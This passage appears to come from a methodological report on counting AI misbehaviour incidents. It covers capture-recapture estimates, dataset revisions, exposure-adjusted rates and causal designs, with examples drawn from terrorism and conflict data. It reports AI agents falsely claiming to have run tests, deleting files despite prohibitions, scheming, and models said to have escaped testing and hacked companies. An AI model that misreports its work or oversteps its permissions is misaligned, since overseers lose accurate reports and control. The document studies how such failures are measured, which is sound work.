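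A report through one of these routes can still prompt a report through another. For example, a post about a deleted database may go viral and lead the company to search its logs or a journalist to write a story. Compilers should therefore count an incident as found twice only if the two reports go back to different original informants. By that rule, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police counts as found once, because every account of it depends on Anthropic's disclosure.

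Matching would also be difficult because the Observatory removes usernames and companies may withhold the names of affected organisations. A government body with access to both sets of records could match them confidentially and publish only the totals.

Independent lists that each catch a small share of incidents will have few incidents in common. Suppose there are 100,000 incidents, and users' posts and a company's log review each catch a random 1%. Each list has 1,000 incidents, and on average they share 10. By chance they could easily share 5 or 16, which would give estimates of 200,000 or 62,500 total incidents.

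An estimate can show a trend correctly even if it is wrong in absolute terms. Suppose the lists of 60 and 50 incidents with 20 in common describe October, and by March they have grown to 180 and 150, with 120 in common. The number of recorded incidents has grown 2.3-fold, from 90 to 210, but the estimated total has grown only 1.5-fold, from 150 to 225. Most of the apparent growth came from better reporting. If dependence between the lists makes both estimates too low by the same proportion, the 1.5-fold growth is still correct. But if journalists began to follow users' posts more closely during those months, some of the new overlap comes from copying, and the real growth was larger.

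### Incidents with no chance of being recorded

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of incidents only among those that had some chance of being listed. Suppose agents falsely report that they tested some code, but the code works and no user checks the claim. These incidents appear on neither list. With 60 incidents on list A, 50 on list B and 20 on both, the estimate is 150 however many of these unlisted incidents there are.

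Much covert behaviour goes unrecorded because nobody notices it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose posts on X partly to avoid the bias of news reports, but users can only post about what they notice. Adding regulators' files wouldn't help if the company hadn't noticed the behaviour either.

Reviewing a random sample of company logs could uncover some of these cases. If an agent falsely claimed to have run tests, a reviewer could discover this by checking the commands it ran. But the reviewer couldn't detect the false claim if the log recorded only the agent's own account of its work.

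## Revisions, versions and changed rules

Four things can change an incident count even when AI systems behave as before: late reports, corrected records, changed rules, and changed coders or tools. A late report may come from a company that reviews its old logs and finds incidents from months whose totals compilers have already published.

| Change | Example | Effect on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | A lawsuit filed in June describes harm from January | Recent months look too low until the reports arrive |
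| Corrected records | Editors find that two rows describe one deletion | Past totals rise or fall |
| Changed rules | The codebook begins to admit near misses | The count jumps when the rule starts, or every month changes if coders redo the old data |
| Changed coders or tools | A new model replaces the old one | As for a changed rule, but the codebook stays the same |

A late report should raise the total for an earlier period, because the incident happened then. A new rule or a new model can also raise that total, but this rise does not reflect a change in the incidents. Users can tell the two kinds of rise apart only if the compilers record what they changed and when.

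### Numbered releases and live data

The Uppsala programme publishes its event data as a numbered release each year. Version 26.1 covers 1989 to 2025, and its codebook gives 30 March 2026 as the date staff extracted the data. Högbladh tells users to include the version number in every analysis so that others can find the same rows.

The inclusion criteria have not changed since version 1.5, but versions 1.0 and 1.1 left out events from years in which a conflict fell below 25 deaths, such as the Ugandan government's clashes with UNRF II in 1996 and 1998. Someone comparing version 1.1 with version 26.1 would find extra events in Uganda that appear only because the rule changed.

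Each event has kept the same number since version 1.9, so users can trace how later releases changed it. The programme replaced its identifiers for actors and conflicts in version 17.1 because some of the old ones were not unique. It documents the change and provides tables for translating between the two systems.

The programme keeps its criteria fixed, but Högbladh explains that it doesn't try to use the same sources every year, because news agencies' coverage varies so much that the result would be a very poor sample. Where international news is thin, coders add local media, reports by aid and human rights groups, and truth commissions. Fixed criteria mean that a trend can't come from a change in the rules, but it can still come from a change in coverage.

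For users who can't wait for the yearly release, the programme also publishes monthly "candidate" events, with a status field that marks those still under review. UCDP warns that the yearly dataset will omit some candidate events and include new ones. Version numbers distinguish monthly releases, such as 26.0.7, from yearly ones, such as 26.1.

The Global Terrorism Database's staff ran a trial to measure how much provisional data can change. They recorded the attacks of April 2021 within days, then coded them again through the normal, slower process (Miller and Wingenroth, 2023, *Global Terrorism Database*). 84% of records did not change after their first week in the database. The provisional number of deaths was right for 91% of attacks, and the provisional target type was right for 76%.

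The total was much less stable. Staff created 1,084 records and deleted 57, only two of them because of new information. They then removed every attack that lacked an independent, high-quality source, which cut the total from 1,027 to 794. If March's final count had also been 794, comparing it with April's provisional count of 1,027 would have shown a 29% rise.

ACLED updates a live dataset every week and revises past events in place. This gets corrections to users quickly, but two researchers who download data for the same country and year a few months apart may get different totals. Each has to keep the downloaded file and record the download date.

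A column showing when each row was added can't replace that file. According to the documentation for GDELT Cloud, an online event-data service, filtering by coding date returns the right rows but with today's values. If a coder has since changed an event's date, the event may have moved to another month's file.

### The Global Terrorism Database

Four organisations have collected the Global Terrorism Database in turn.

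| Attacks | Collector | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1997 | Pinkerton, a private security firm | Recorded attacks as they happened |
| 1998 to March 2008 | Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies | Mostly searched archives years later |
| April 2008 to October 2011 | Institute for the Study of Violent Groups | Recorded attacks at about the time they happened |
| From November 2011 | START | Searched far more sources, with software to filter them |

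START's *History of the GTD* says that some news sources had disappeared by the time the second team searched the archives. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) warns that changes in the number of attacks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012 may be partly due to how the data was collected.

Pinkerton lost the 1993 records in an office move. START later found sources for only about 15% of that year's attacks. It leaves the year out of the main file so that users don't mistake the partial count for a drop in terrorism.

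The second team also used new inclusion criteria, which START applied to the older data. Between April and December 2008, 17 coders reviewed every pre-1998 attack and removed those that did not meet the new criteria, according to START's *Data Collection Methodology*. They could do this because Pinkerton had used a broad definition. Coders can apply a narrower rule to old data by deleting rows, but to apply a wider rule they need the reports that their predecessors rejected.

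Changes in search methods were harder to undo. *The Benefits and Drawbacks of Methodological Advancements in Data Collection and Coding* (Jensen 2013) discusses START's switch in 2012 from about 300 news sources a year to more than 1,500. The number of recorded attacks rose sharply, and START acknowledged that comparing 2011 with 2012 "likely overstates" the increase.

START argued that some of the rise was real, and gave Nigeria as an example. Recorded attacks there rose from 173 to 597, and those by the Islamist group Boko Haram rose from 124 to more than 400. Boko Haram's growth is well documented, but attacks not attributed to it also rose, from 49 to as many as 196. That increase could reflect wider unrest or a broader search for incidents.

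The dispute became public in 2014, when Robert Pape and two colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in Good Authority's *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks* that START had improved its search without going back over earlier years. They compared START's figures for suicide attacks with those from their own database.

| Suicide attacks | 2007 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
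| Global Terrorism Database | 359 | 619 | +72% |
| Chicago database | 521 | 423 | −19% |

These figures come from their follow-up, Good Authority's *How to fix the flaws in the Global Terrorism Database*. The Chicago team found 162 more attacks than START in 2007, which fits the charge that START undercounted attacks in the Iraq war. But it also found 196 fewer in 2013, which gaps in START's older data can't explain. The Chicago database requires two independent sources for each attack, so it may have left out attacks that START's wider search found in only one source.

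START's researchers replied on the site Good Authority that their inclusion standards had not changed, although they accepted that access to news had changed enormously. They later pointed out that both databases showed the number of countries with more than ten suicide attacks rising from three to seven. Because two separate collections agree on that finding, it is more secure than either total. It shows that suicide attacks had spread, which could happen even if their total number fell.

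Pape and colleagues proposed that START collect one year of data with both the old and the new methods and measure the difference. START's researchers answered in *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* (Good Authority, 2014) that old sources vanish, so no amount of money would let them collect the past data again with today's methods. That is a good objection to redoing 40 years of data, but a weaker one to running both methods side by side in 2012, when the sources were still available. START could also have roughly estimated the difference by counting how many of the 2012 attacks appeared in the 300 or so sources that collectors had used before.

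### Changes under way in AI datasets

The AI Incident Database is starting to mix records made under different rules. Version 2 of the guide by Atherton and McGregor applies by default to new incidents and to old ones that editors are revising. Broader changes to old records are supposed to be made through planned projects, with a recoverable record of what changed. This is a reasonable way to use editors' time, but it leaves a break in the data around October 2026. The break may be gradual, because editors were already following some of the new rules before they were written down.

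Tags for AI agents are likely to create false trends. Version 2 expands the vocabulary for agents and coding assistants, but editors who revise an old incident for another reason don't have to fill in its missing system tags. A chart of incidents tagged "AI agent systems" could therefore rise partly because editors use the tag more often. The Global Terrorism Database has a similar gap. Its coders marked doubtful attacks as possible state violence only for events after 2012, so a missing label on an earlier event doesn't show that they had ruled out state violence.

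Merging duplicate names can also change a company's incident total. Suppose the database lists 30 incidents under "Acme AI" and 20 under "Acme AI Inc.", with 5 listed under both. After an editor merges the two names, Acme AI has 45 incidents, although no new ones have been added. Editors can't reverse a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers who analyse companies over time to record their download date.

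CSET's annotators stopped applying its harm labels in 2024. If a user charts those labels by year and treats blanks as zeros, harm appears to vanish. The compilers should mark later incidents as "not coded". The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) favours classification schemes whose owners will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents.

MIT plans to reclassify the whole archive, which avoids the break in the series that would result from switching models for new incidents only. But this will also change figures that people have already cited, and users won't know whether a changed label came from the new model or the revised prompt unless MIT tests them separately.

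Some labels will change only because a model can answer differently each time it runs. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average. That suggests roughly 100 labels in each field could change in an archive of about 1,700 incidents. Running the new model several times would show how much of the revision is noise.

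### Measuring the effect of a new rule

Compilers can estimate how much a new rule changes the count with a bridging sample, a set of reports coded under both rules. Suppose a dataset has 400 incidents in its last year under the old rule and 624 in its first year under the new one, a rise of 56%. The compilers draw 200 reports at random from the earlier year, including some they had rejected. Of these, 100 qualify under the old rule and 130 under the new one.

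The new rule therefore produces 1.3 times as many incidents from the same reports, assuming each report describes one incident. The comparable growth is

(624 ÷ 400) ÷ (130 ÷ 100) = 1.2

or 20% instead of 56%. Put another way, the earlier year would have had about 520 incidents under the new rule. The estimate is still rough. If the new rule admits everything the old one did plus those 30 extra reports, sampling error alone puts the growth between about 8% and 30%.

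An analyst who applies the same correction to other years assumes that the ratio of 1.3 holds for them, but it may differ from year to year. If the compilers also take 200 reports from the later year, and 80 qualify under the old rule and 120 under the new one, the ratio for that year is 1.5. The later year would then have had only 416 incidents under the old rule, a rise of 4%.

Growth figures of 20% under the new rule and 4% under the old one can both be correct. Here, most of the increase is in cases that only the new rule includes, such as near misses. Researchers would need samples from both years, not just the earlier one, to see this.

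A bridging sample can measure the effect of a new model or a new rule, but not of a wider search, because it contains only reports that the compilers already have. To measure the effect of a wider search, they need to run it alongside the old one for a few months and compare the results.

### A checklist for each release

1. Freeze a numbered copy, state the extraction date and mark recent months as provisional. Keep the earlier releases available too, since users may not be allowed to share them. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that researchers need permission to post its data in a journal's replication archive.
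2. Publish a dated change log that gives the number of rows added or removed by late reports, corrections, new rules and new coders or tools. Large single corrections need their own entry. In 2017, for example, START replaced a blank with an estimate of the people injured in New York on 11 September 2001, which greatly changed the statistics. The log should also keep pace with practice. The compilers of Parus Analytics' *PITF Atrocities codebook* called one version "long-overdue" because their procedures had been changing for more than a decade.
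3. Keep the old codes in their own columns when coders or models replace them. Users can then repeat a published analysis and see which incidents changed category.
4. Record the codebook version, the model version and the full prompt for every row, or the coding team if people did the work.
5. Include the bridging sample, with both sets of codes and the rejected reports. If the model and the rules change together, code the sample with the old model under the new rules as well, so that users can separate the two effects.

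## When a rising count shows a rising failure rate

Even with fixed rules and stable coders, a dataset can record more incidents when AI systems fail no more often than before. The expected count for any month is

expected count = exposure × failure rate × reporting rate × capture rate + false positives

The capture rate is the share of reported cases that the compilers' search and coding pick up. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in several of them can change the count a lot. In this invented example, each factor rises by 49% and there are no false positives.

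| Factor | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent sessions) | 1,000,000 | 1,490,000 |
| Failure rate (per 1,000 sessions) | 1 | 1.49 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 7.45% |
| Capture rate | 50% | 74.5% |
| Expected count | 25 | 123 |

The count rises 4.9-fold, as the Loss of Control Observatory's did, but the failure rate rises by only half.

### What the 4.9-fold rise leaves open

The Observatory counted 65 scheming-related incidents in the 32 days to 12 November 2025 and 319 in the 32 days to 12 March 2026. Some news coverage treated the increase as a change in how AI systems behave. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes The Guardian describing "a five-fold rise in misbehavior". Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with two other data series from X.

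| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

If X users had posted more about AI misbehaviour, incidents should have grown only about 1.7-fold, and if they had complained more about AI in general, only about 1.3-fold. Both explanations for the rise are therefore unlikely. A constant false-positive rate can't account for it either, as the earlier calculation showed.

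But the mix of posts may have changed. Suppose a screened post about a coding agent has a 2% chance of yielding an incident, and one about a chatbot has a 0.1% chance. If posts about agents grew from about 6% to 26% of the total, the count would rise from 65 to 319 even if both chances stayed the same. That is a large shift, but OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months. The count would also rise if posts contained more convincing evidence, because more of them would pass the Observatory's cut-off.

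The number of screened posts also depends partly on the failure rate, because people post about misbehavior more often when agents misbehave more often. Dividing incidents by screened posts therefore removes some of the rise that researchers want to measure. Incidents per screened post nearly tripled, but the true change in the failure rate could be larger or smaller.

The search terms may have slightly favoured the later months. They include "openclaw", the name of a product that did not exist when the collection period began, so somebody must have finished the list after the period started. A tool that was popular in October but forgotten by March could be missing. The list also includes "ai", which limits the effect.

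Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim to have separated these explanations, and they write that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. To estimate propensity, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't, and they can't get that number from posts on X.

### Why small p-values do not settle it

A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if the underlying daily rate had not changed. For the Observatory's daily counts, it is about 5 in a trillion, which is overwhelming evidence that the count rose. But the test would have given much the same result if users had become five times as likely to post and agents had behaved as before.

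Chance is a small part of the uncertainty here. If the incidents are independent, the uncertainty from random variation runs from about 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold growth in the count.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the trend across all five months, and found that the count grew by about 47% a month. After they controlled for the two series of posts, their coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month, so changes in posting accounted for a good part of the trend. The p-value for the remaining trend was below one in a billion, but it rose to 0.006 when they allowed for more day-to-day variation.

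That is still below the usual 0.05 threshold. But a regression can adjust only for the variables in it, and neither series measures how much people used agents or how complete their screenshots were.

### The record of July 2026

In August 2026, the Observatory reported that incidents had almost doubled in a month. The News International ran the headline *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the figures from the report, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published on 28 August. The table compares these figures with those in the earlier paper.

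| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days to 12 March | 319 | 10.0 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August | 338 | 11.3 |

The 30-day average to 7 August set a record, 7% above the March peak of 10.5 incidents a day. July itself did not set a record, because the daily average was slightly higher in the 32 days to 12 March. The March peak is equivalent to about 315 incidents in 30 days, and chance alone would often produce a 7% gap between two totals of about that size.

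The daily count doubled from June to July, which is too large a rise to be chance, but it had fallen by about half between March and June, so it was nearly the same in July as in March. If people used agents more in July than in March, and the reporting and capture rates stayed the same, the failure rate fell.

That comparison also assumes that the Observatory's method stayed the same. Neither Sina nor InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports whether the Observatory changed its search terms, coding model or merging rules after March, or whether it recalculated earlier months, so a revision is possible.

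Even the start date of the series is unclear. The paper's data begin on 12 October 2025, but The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that monitoring began in November. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents "in 2026". Sina's headline also refers to 2026, but its article gives a total of 1,664 by 9 August with no start date. The average since 12 March was 6.4 incidents a day if that total includes all 698 of the paper's incidents, and higher if it covers only 2026.

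Publicity may have contributed to July's rise. News broke that month that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies, a story covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. People who had just read about it had more reason to check on their own agents and to post about anything odd. The Observatory could check its daily counts for this effect. If publicity caused the rise, the rise should have begun after the news broke, and might have been larger for OpenAI and Anthropic.

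InternetUA reports that the Observatory cautions that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems. It also reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences had grown. People giving agents access to more of their files and accounts would explain that growth, even if the agents made the same mistakes just as often, but a general increase in posting would not.

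### Whether a count is a lower bound

According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory says its figures probably understate the problem because they include only incidents that someone noticed and posted about. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* extends this argument to incident databases in general and treats recorded harm as a "hard lower bound" on the real total. Its appendix adds that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

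This is convincing for very common harms. The researchers estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching rows that year. Removing duplicates and composite stories left three incidents, but even the uncorrected 77 is far below 4 million.

The argument is weaker for rare harms. The researchers used a language model to estimate from the AI Incident Database how many people US police had wrongly arrested because of facial-recognition errors. Its estimate for 2024 was 15 to 71. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had documented two such arrests that year and ten across all years. The ACLU may have missed some, or the model may have counted arrests from earlier years that the 2024 records mentioned. Until somebody checks the cases, 15 is not a reliable minimum.

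A few broad entries can also make up most of the total. In the self-harm study, the supposed lower bound from the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 10,014 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all the increase. One was about OpenAI's statistics on users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. In the same way, the OECD monitor's row for the Observatory's July total could add 300 incidents to a count.

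The Observatory's 698 incidents very probably undercount how often agents acted against instructions during those months. But agents may have schemed fewer than 698 times, because the ordinary errors included in the count could outnumber the cases of scheming that nobody reported.

Two lower bounds can't establish a trend, even if both are correct. "At least 65" in the first month and "at least 319" in the last would both be true if the real number had fallen from 10,000 to 5,000. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* therefore bases its trends on separate estimates of total harm, and uses the database counts mainly to rule out estimates that are too low.

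### Dividing by exposure

The framework's method, called SORT, begins with a question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For coding agents, the question might be "Among agent sessions in which the user has forbidden deletions, in how many does the agent delete a file each month?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure. Researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how much each grew.

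The method's best example concerns self-driving vehicles in the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9-fold |
| Miles driven (estimated) | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3-fold |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 42% lower |

The count nearly doubled while the rate fell by about 40%. The law requires companies to report these crashes, so a change in reporting habits is a less likely explanation than it would be for posts on X.

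The mileage is less certain. To estimate it for 2025, the researchers extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and averaged two estimates of its share of the miles driven, 49% and 68%. Either estimate alone would give roughly 230 million or 140 million miles, and about 4.4 or 7.5 reports per million miles. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

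The chatbot example is less convincing. The researchers estimate that conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while harmful responses rose only 1.7-fold. But they calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates based on OpenAI's figures for its own models, and they applied those rates to every company's chatbots. The calculation can't confirm that the failure rate fell, because they had already assumed it did.

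### What a defensible trend needs

Usage data for agents must measure how much the agents do, as well as how many people use them. Suppose the number of users doubles, each user runs 1.5 times as many sessions, and each session contains 1.6 times as many actions. Total actions rise 4.8-fold. If the failure rate per action stays constant, incidents per user will still rise 2.4-fold. AI companies could make it possible to compare incidents with actions by publishing monthly counts of sessions and actions for each model version, with separate figures for agents that have permission to delete files.

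Researchers also need a fixed panel of sources and searches. They could choose a set of X accounts in advance, run the same queries on them every month, and report separately anything that only a new query finds. This would remove growth that comes from new people joining the discussion, although the count could still rise if the panel's members started using agents more or posting more often. When the codebook or coding model has to change, researchers can measure the effect by coding a bridging sample with both the old and new versions.

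A control series should be subject to the same exposure and reporting habits as the incidents, but shouldn't depend on misalignment. Negative posts about AI are a poor control because many people who write them may never have run an agent. Developers' screenshots of ordinary agent faults, such as timeouts and failed installations, would be better. Suppose these rose from 200 to 800 a month while misalignment incidents rose 4.9-fold. Most of the growth in incidents would then probably come from more use or more posting, since incidents would have risen only 1.2-fold relative to ordinary faults. If the software had meanwhile become more reliable, ordinary faults would have grown more slowly than use, and the comparison would exaggerate the rise in misalignment. A second control would help detect this.

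The OECD charts incidents and hazards on its monitor's website as a percentage of all AI events in the news. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. The percentage is a simple way to adjust for growing interest in AI, but many more stories about AI companies' share prices would also lower it, even if no system became safer.

Trends should use the date when the system acted. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026, and notes that editors add IDs after the events. The 148 is therefore the number of incidents editors added in those months, not the number that happened in them.

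Nobody knows how much reporting changed, so researchers should publish results under several stated assumptions. For the Observatory's 4.9-fold rise, the table shows the last month's failure rate as a multiple of the first month's.

| Growth in use of agents | Reporting and capture unchanged | Their combined effect up 1.5-fold | Their combined effect doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
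| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

These figures assume no false positives. If a constant 0.1% of screened posts were false positives, real incidents would have grown about 8-fold, which would make each figure about 1.6 times higher.

If the count contains no false positives, the failure rate rose only if the combined growth in use, reporting and capture was less than 4.9-fold over about four months. AI companies' usage records could resolve much of this uncertainty. For example, if they showed that agent sessions had tripled, the failure rate would have risen unless the combined growth in reporting and capture was more than about 1.6-fold.

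## What incident data can say about causes

People who ask why AI agents fail may want to know what caused a particular incident or what makes such incidents more frequent. An agent might delete a folder because the instruction forbidding it had dropped out of the model's context, whereas a rise in such incidents might come from a new model or longer sessions. A coder with a full log can sometimes explain a particular incident in a cause field, but cause fields can't explain a change in frequency, however many are completed.

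Suppose coders attribute 30 deletions in May and 60 in June to an agent losing context. The June version may lose context more often, or twice as many people may have run long sessions. Coders couldn't tell which from the entries alone. The AI Incident Database's records support even weaker conclusions about causes. Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" in an incident does not prove that it had a technical defect.

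### Why a record of failures is not enough

An incident dataset contains only sessions in which something went wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded deletions involved agents with access to the user's whole disk. Whether this is evidence that full access causes deletions depends on how common full access was in all sessions, including those without incidents.

| Share of all sessions with full access | Deletion rate with full access, compared with limited access |
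|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 95% | About one-fifth as high |

The dataset would contain the same 100 rows in all three cases.

Comparing two products is harder still, because their users may report failures at different rates. Suppose two models each fail 1,000 times in 10 million sessions. Developers use one model and report 10% of its failures, while consumers use the other and report 1%. The dataset then has 100 incidents for the developers' model and 10 for the consumers' model, although the two are equally reliable.

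Dividing by the number of sessions doesn't help, since it is the same for both models. An analyst also can't adjust for user type, because all the developers use one model and all the consumers use the other.

### Mobile phones and violence in Africa

Conflict researchers had a similar problem when they studied mobile phones. In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued that phones make political violence more likely because they help rebel groups coordinate attacks and check that members do their share. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 km across and noted whether each had mobile coverage in 2007 and whether the Uppsala data recorded a deadly event there in 2008. Of these squares, 37% had coverage and 3.3% had a deadly event.

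They adjusted for population, income, terrain, earlier conflict, and distance to the capital and the border. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of recorded violence. Depending on the statistical model, coverage added 0.5 to 3 percentage points, an increase of 50% to nearly 300%.

Phones also make it easier to tell a journalist about an attack. Pierskalla and Hollenbach thought the risk of bias from this was small, because the Uppsala coders use local as well as international sources and because deaths attract coverage. They also found a weaker effect far from capitals, where they expected phones to affect reporting most.

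Two of their other checks could not have detected reporting bias. One used differences in how well countries regulate telecommunications, assuming that regulation affects violence only through phone coverage. The other followed the same grid squares over three years. But phone coverage helps witnesses reach journalists whatever the reason an area has it, and it does so as soon as it arrives.

*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) tested the reporting explanation in Afghanistan, where US military records included almost all insurgent attacks. Weidmann identified which of these attacks had appeared in the international news, and found that attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to appear. Weidmann then estimated the effect of mobile coverage on violence from each source. It seemed to increase violence in the news data but had no effect in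 the military data.

Weidmann had no military records for Africa, so the test there used the number of deaths in each attack. Weidmann explains that an attack that kills 20 people will reach the news with or without phones, so if the apparent effect of phones comes from reporting, it should shrink as deaths rise. The effect did shrink in the African data, and Weidmann concluded that this was consistent with reporting bias producing much of the original finding.

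Hollenbach and Pierskalla, the original researchers, replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). They added invented violent events to squares without phone coverage, to represent attacks that the news had missed, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times for each assumed level of under-reporting. According to their appendix, if the data held only 80% of the events they would have held with full phone coverage, the estimated effect stayed above zero in 99.9% of simulations that compared squares in one year and in 93% of those in the three-year analysis. At 75%, the three-year figure fell to 86%, or to 66% if they placed the invented events completely at random.

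These percentages show how often the effect remained positive, but not how large it was. In one of the reply's scenarios, an event has a 50% chance of entering the data without coverage and a 57% chance with it, so reporting alone would make violence look 1.14 times as common in areas with coverage. As a rough correction, dividing the original estimates by 1.14 reduces the lowest from a 1.5-fold increase to about 1.3-fold, and the highest from nearly 4-fold to about 3.5-fold. If coverage made an event 1.5 times as likely to enter the data, the same correction would reduce the lowest estimate to no increase.

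The reply also showed that the result of the severity test depends on which estimate of deaths is used. When Hollenbach and Pierskalla ranked events by Uppsala's high estimate, the effect in the one-year comparison shrank with severity, as Weidmann had found. When they used the best estimate, the effect did not shrink in that comparison, and it grew with severity in the three-year analysis. Neither ranking is precise, because hundreds of events had the same small number of deaths.

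Hollenbach and Pierskalla's argument about distance from the capital is weaker than it looks because it assumes that phones improve reporting most in remote places. They concede that the prediction reverses if phones improve reporting more in cities. Journalists can miss many events in cities too. *Systematic measurement error in election violence data* compared event datasets with surveys of election monitors and found under-reporting particularly in densely populated areas. The errors were large enough to produce statistically significant relationships where none existed.

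In Afghanistan, the apparent increase disappeared when checked against military records. In Africa, there is probably still some positive association, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable. There may also be real differences between countries. In Iraq, another study based on military reports found fewer attacks where coverage expanded, which its authors attributed to surveillance and tip-offs from residents.

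### When a product change also affects reporting

Changes to AI products can affect both failures and reporting, just as mobile coverage affected both violence and the news about it. Suppose a company adds a panel that lists every file its coding agent is about to delete. Users stop some of the deletions, so unwanted ones fall from 1,000 to 500 a month. But users also notice more of the remaining ones, and the share they post about rises from 2% to 6%. Incidents recorded from these posts rise from 20 to 30, so the panel appears to have made unwanted deletions more common, although it halved them.

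Releasing a new model creates a similar problem, because people try it on unfamiliar tasks and post the results. A new agent framework such as OpenClaw can bring in new users and give agents access to more accounts. If incidents then rise, the cause could be the framework's design, the extra access or the people who chose to install it.

Safety measures can also look more effective than they are, because companies often introduce them after an unusually bad month. Part of such a peak is chance, so incidents tend to fall afterward even if the company changes nothing. An analyst who compared only the months before and after would attribute the whole fall to the measure.

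### Designs that could support a causal claim

Researchers can supply the missing successes by sampling normal use. For each recorded deletion, they could draw four sessions without a deletion from the same product, week and type of task. Suppose 80 of 100 sessions with deletions had full disk access, compared with 200 of 400 ordinary sessions. The odds ratio is

(80 ÷ 20) ÷ (200 ÷ 200) = 4

For rare failures, this means deletions were about four times as frequent with full access. But if users with full access lose more valuable files and are therefore twice as likely to post, deletions were only about twice as frequent. The researchers also can't use this sample to compare products, because they matched the sessions by product.

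Staggering an update's rollout gives a better comparison. Suppose a company gives the update to a random half of its business customers in May and the rest in July. Between April and June, recorded incidents rise from 40 to 60 among customers with the update, and from 40 to 50 among those still waiting. The update's estimated effect is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (50 ÷ 40), or a 1.2-fold increase. Publicity and general growth in use should affect both groups similarly, so they cancel out.

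This design works only if the update doesn't change what users notice or post. An update with the new deletion panel would fail that condition. The company also has to choose the early group at random, because customers who volunteer for early access may give the agent harder tasks. Outsiders could use the design only if the company published its schedule and if each report included the customer's version.

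Incidents at the same company are not independent. *From cell phones to conflict?* (Dafoe and Lyall, 2015) recommends repeating an analysis with larger units when smaller ones depend on each other. Its example is a study that analysed about 680,000 newspaper-days (one newspaper on one day) and then found support for the same conclusion using only about 100 countries. An analyst studying a rollout could likewise compare customers instead of sessions.

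When every customer receives an update at once, researchers can use another type of incident as the control series, provided that users report both types in similar ways. Suppose an update stops agents from deleting files outside the project folder but doesn't stop them from overwriting files. Recorded deletions fall from 100 to 40, while recorded overwrites fall from 100 to 80. If overwrites fell because of less use or less reporting, deletions would have fallen to 80 anyway, so the update halved them. But the block may have led some agents to overwrite files instead of deleting them. Overwrites would then have fallen further without the update, and the comparison would exaggerate the update's effect.

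Weidmann's severity test can also help. If a supposed rise in failures appears only among trivial incidents, better reporting is a likely explanation. The test is less useful for a framework that gives agents wider access, because wider access could increase the number of severe incidents in particular. Researchers should also choose the severity scale before they see the results, given how much the African result depended on the ranking.

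Company logs could serve the purpose that military records served in Afghanistan. A company could run the same detector on random samples of sessions from before and after a release, so that the result would not depend on users noticing a failure. However, a detector designed around the old model's behaviour may miss more of the new model's failures, so people would need to check some of the sessions it did not flag for each model.

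Outsiders may be unable to repeat such a study. Dafoe and Lyall note that nobody could directly replicate the main African phone result, because the industry association that supplied the coverage data did not let the researchers share it. AI companies have similar reasons to keep their logs private. They could let an independent auditor rerun the analysis, preferably with the auditor choosing the sample and the detector.

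Controlled experiments are the best way to test a suspected mechanism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose using real cases to develop hypotheses for experiments. For example, researchers could give an agent the same task 1,000 times with a prohibition on deletion in its context, and 1,000 times after the prohibition has dropped out of the context. Suppose the agent deletes files in 12 of the first 1,000 runs and 48 of the second. Since the two sets differ only in whether the prohibition is in the context, losing the prohibition raised the deletion rate from 1.2% to 4.8%.

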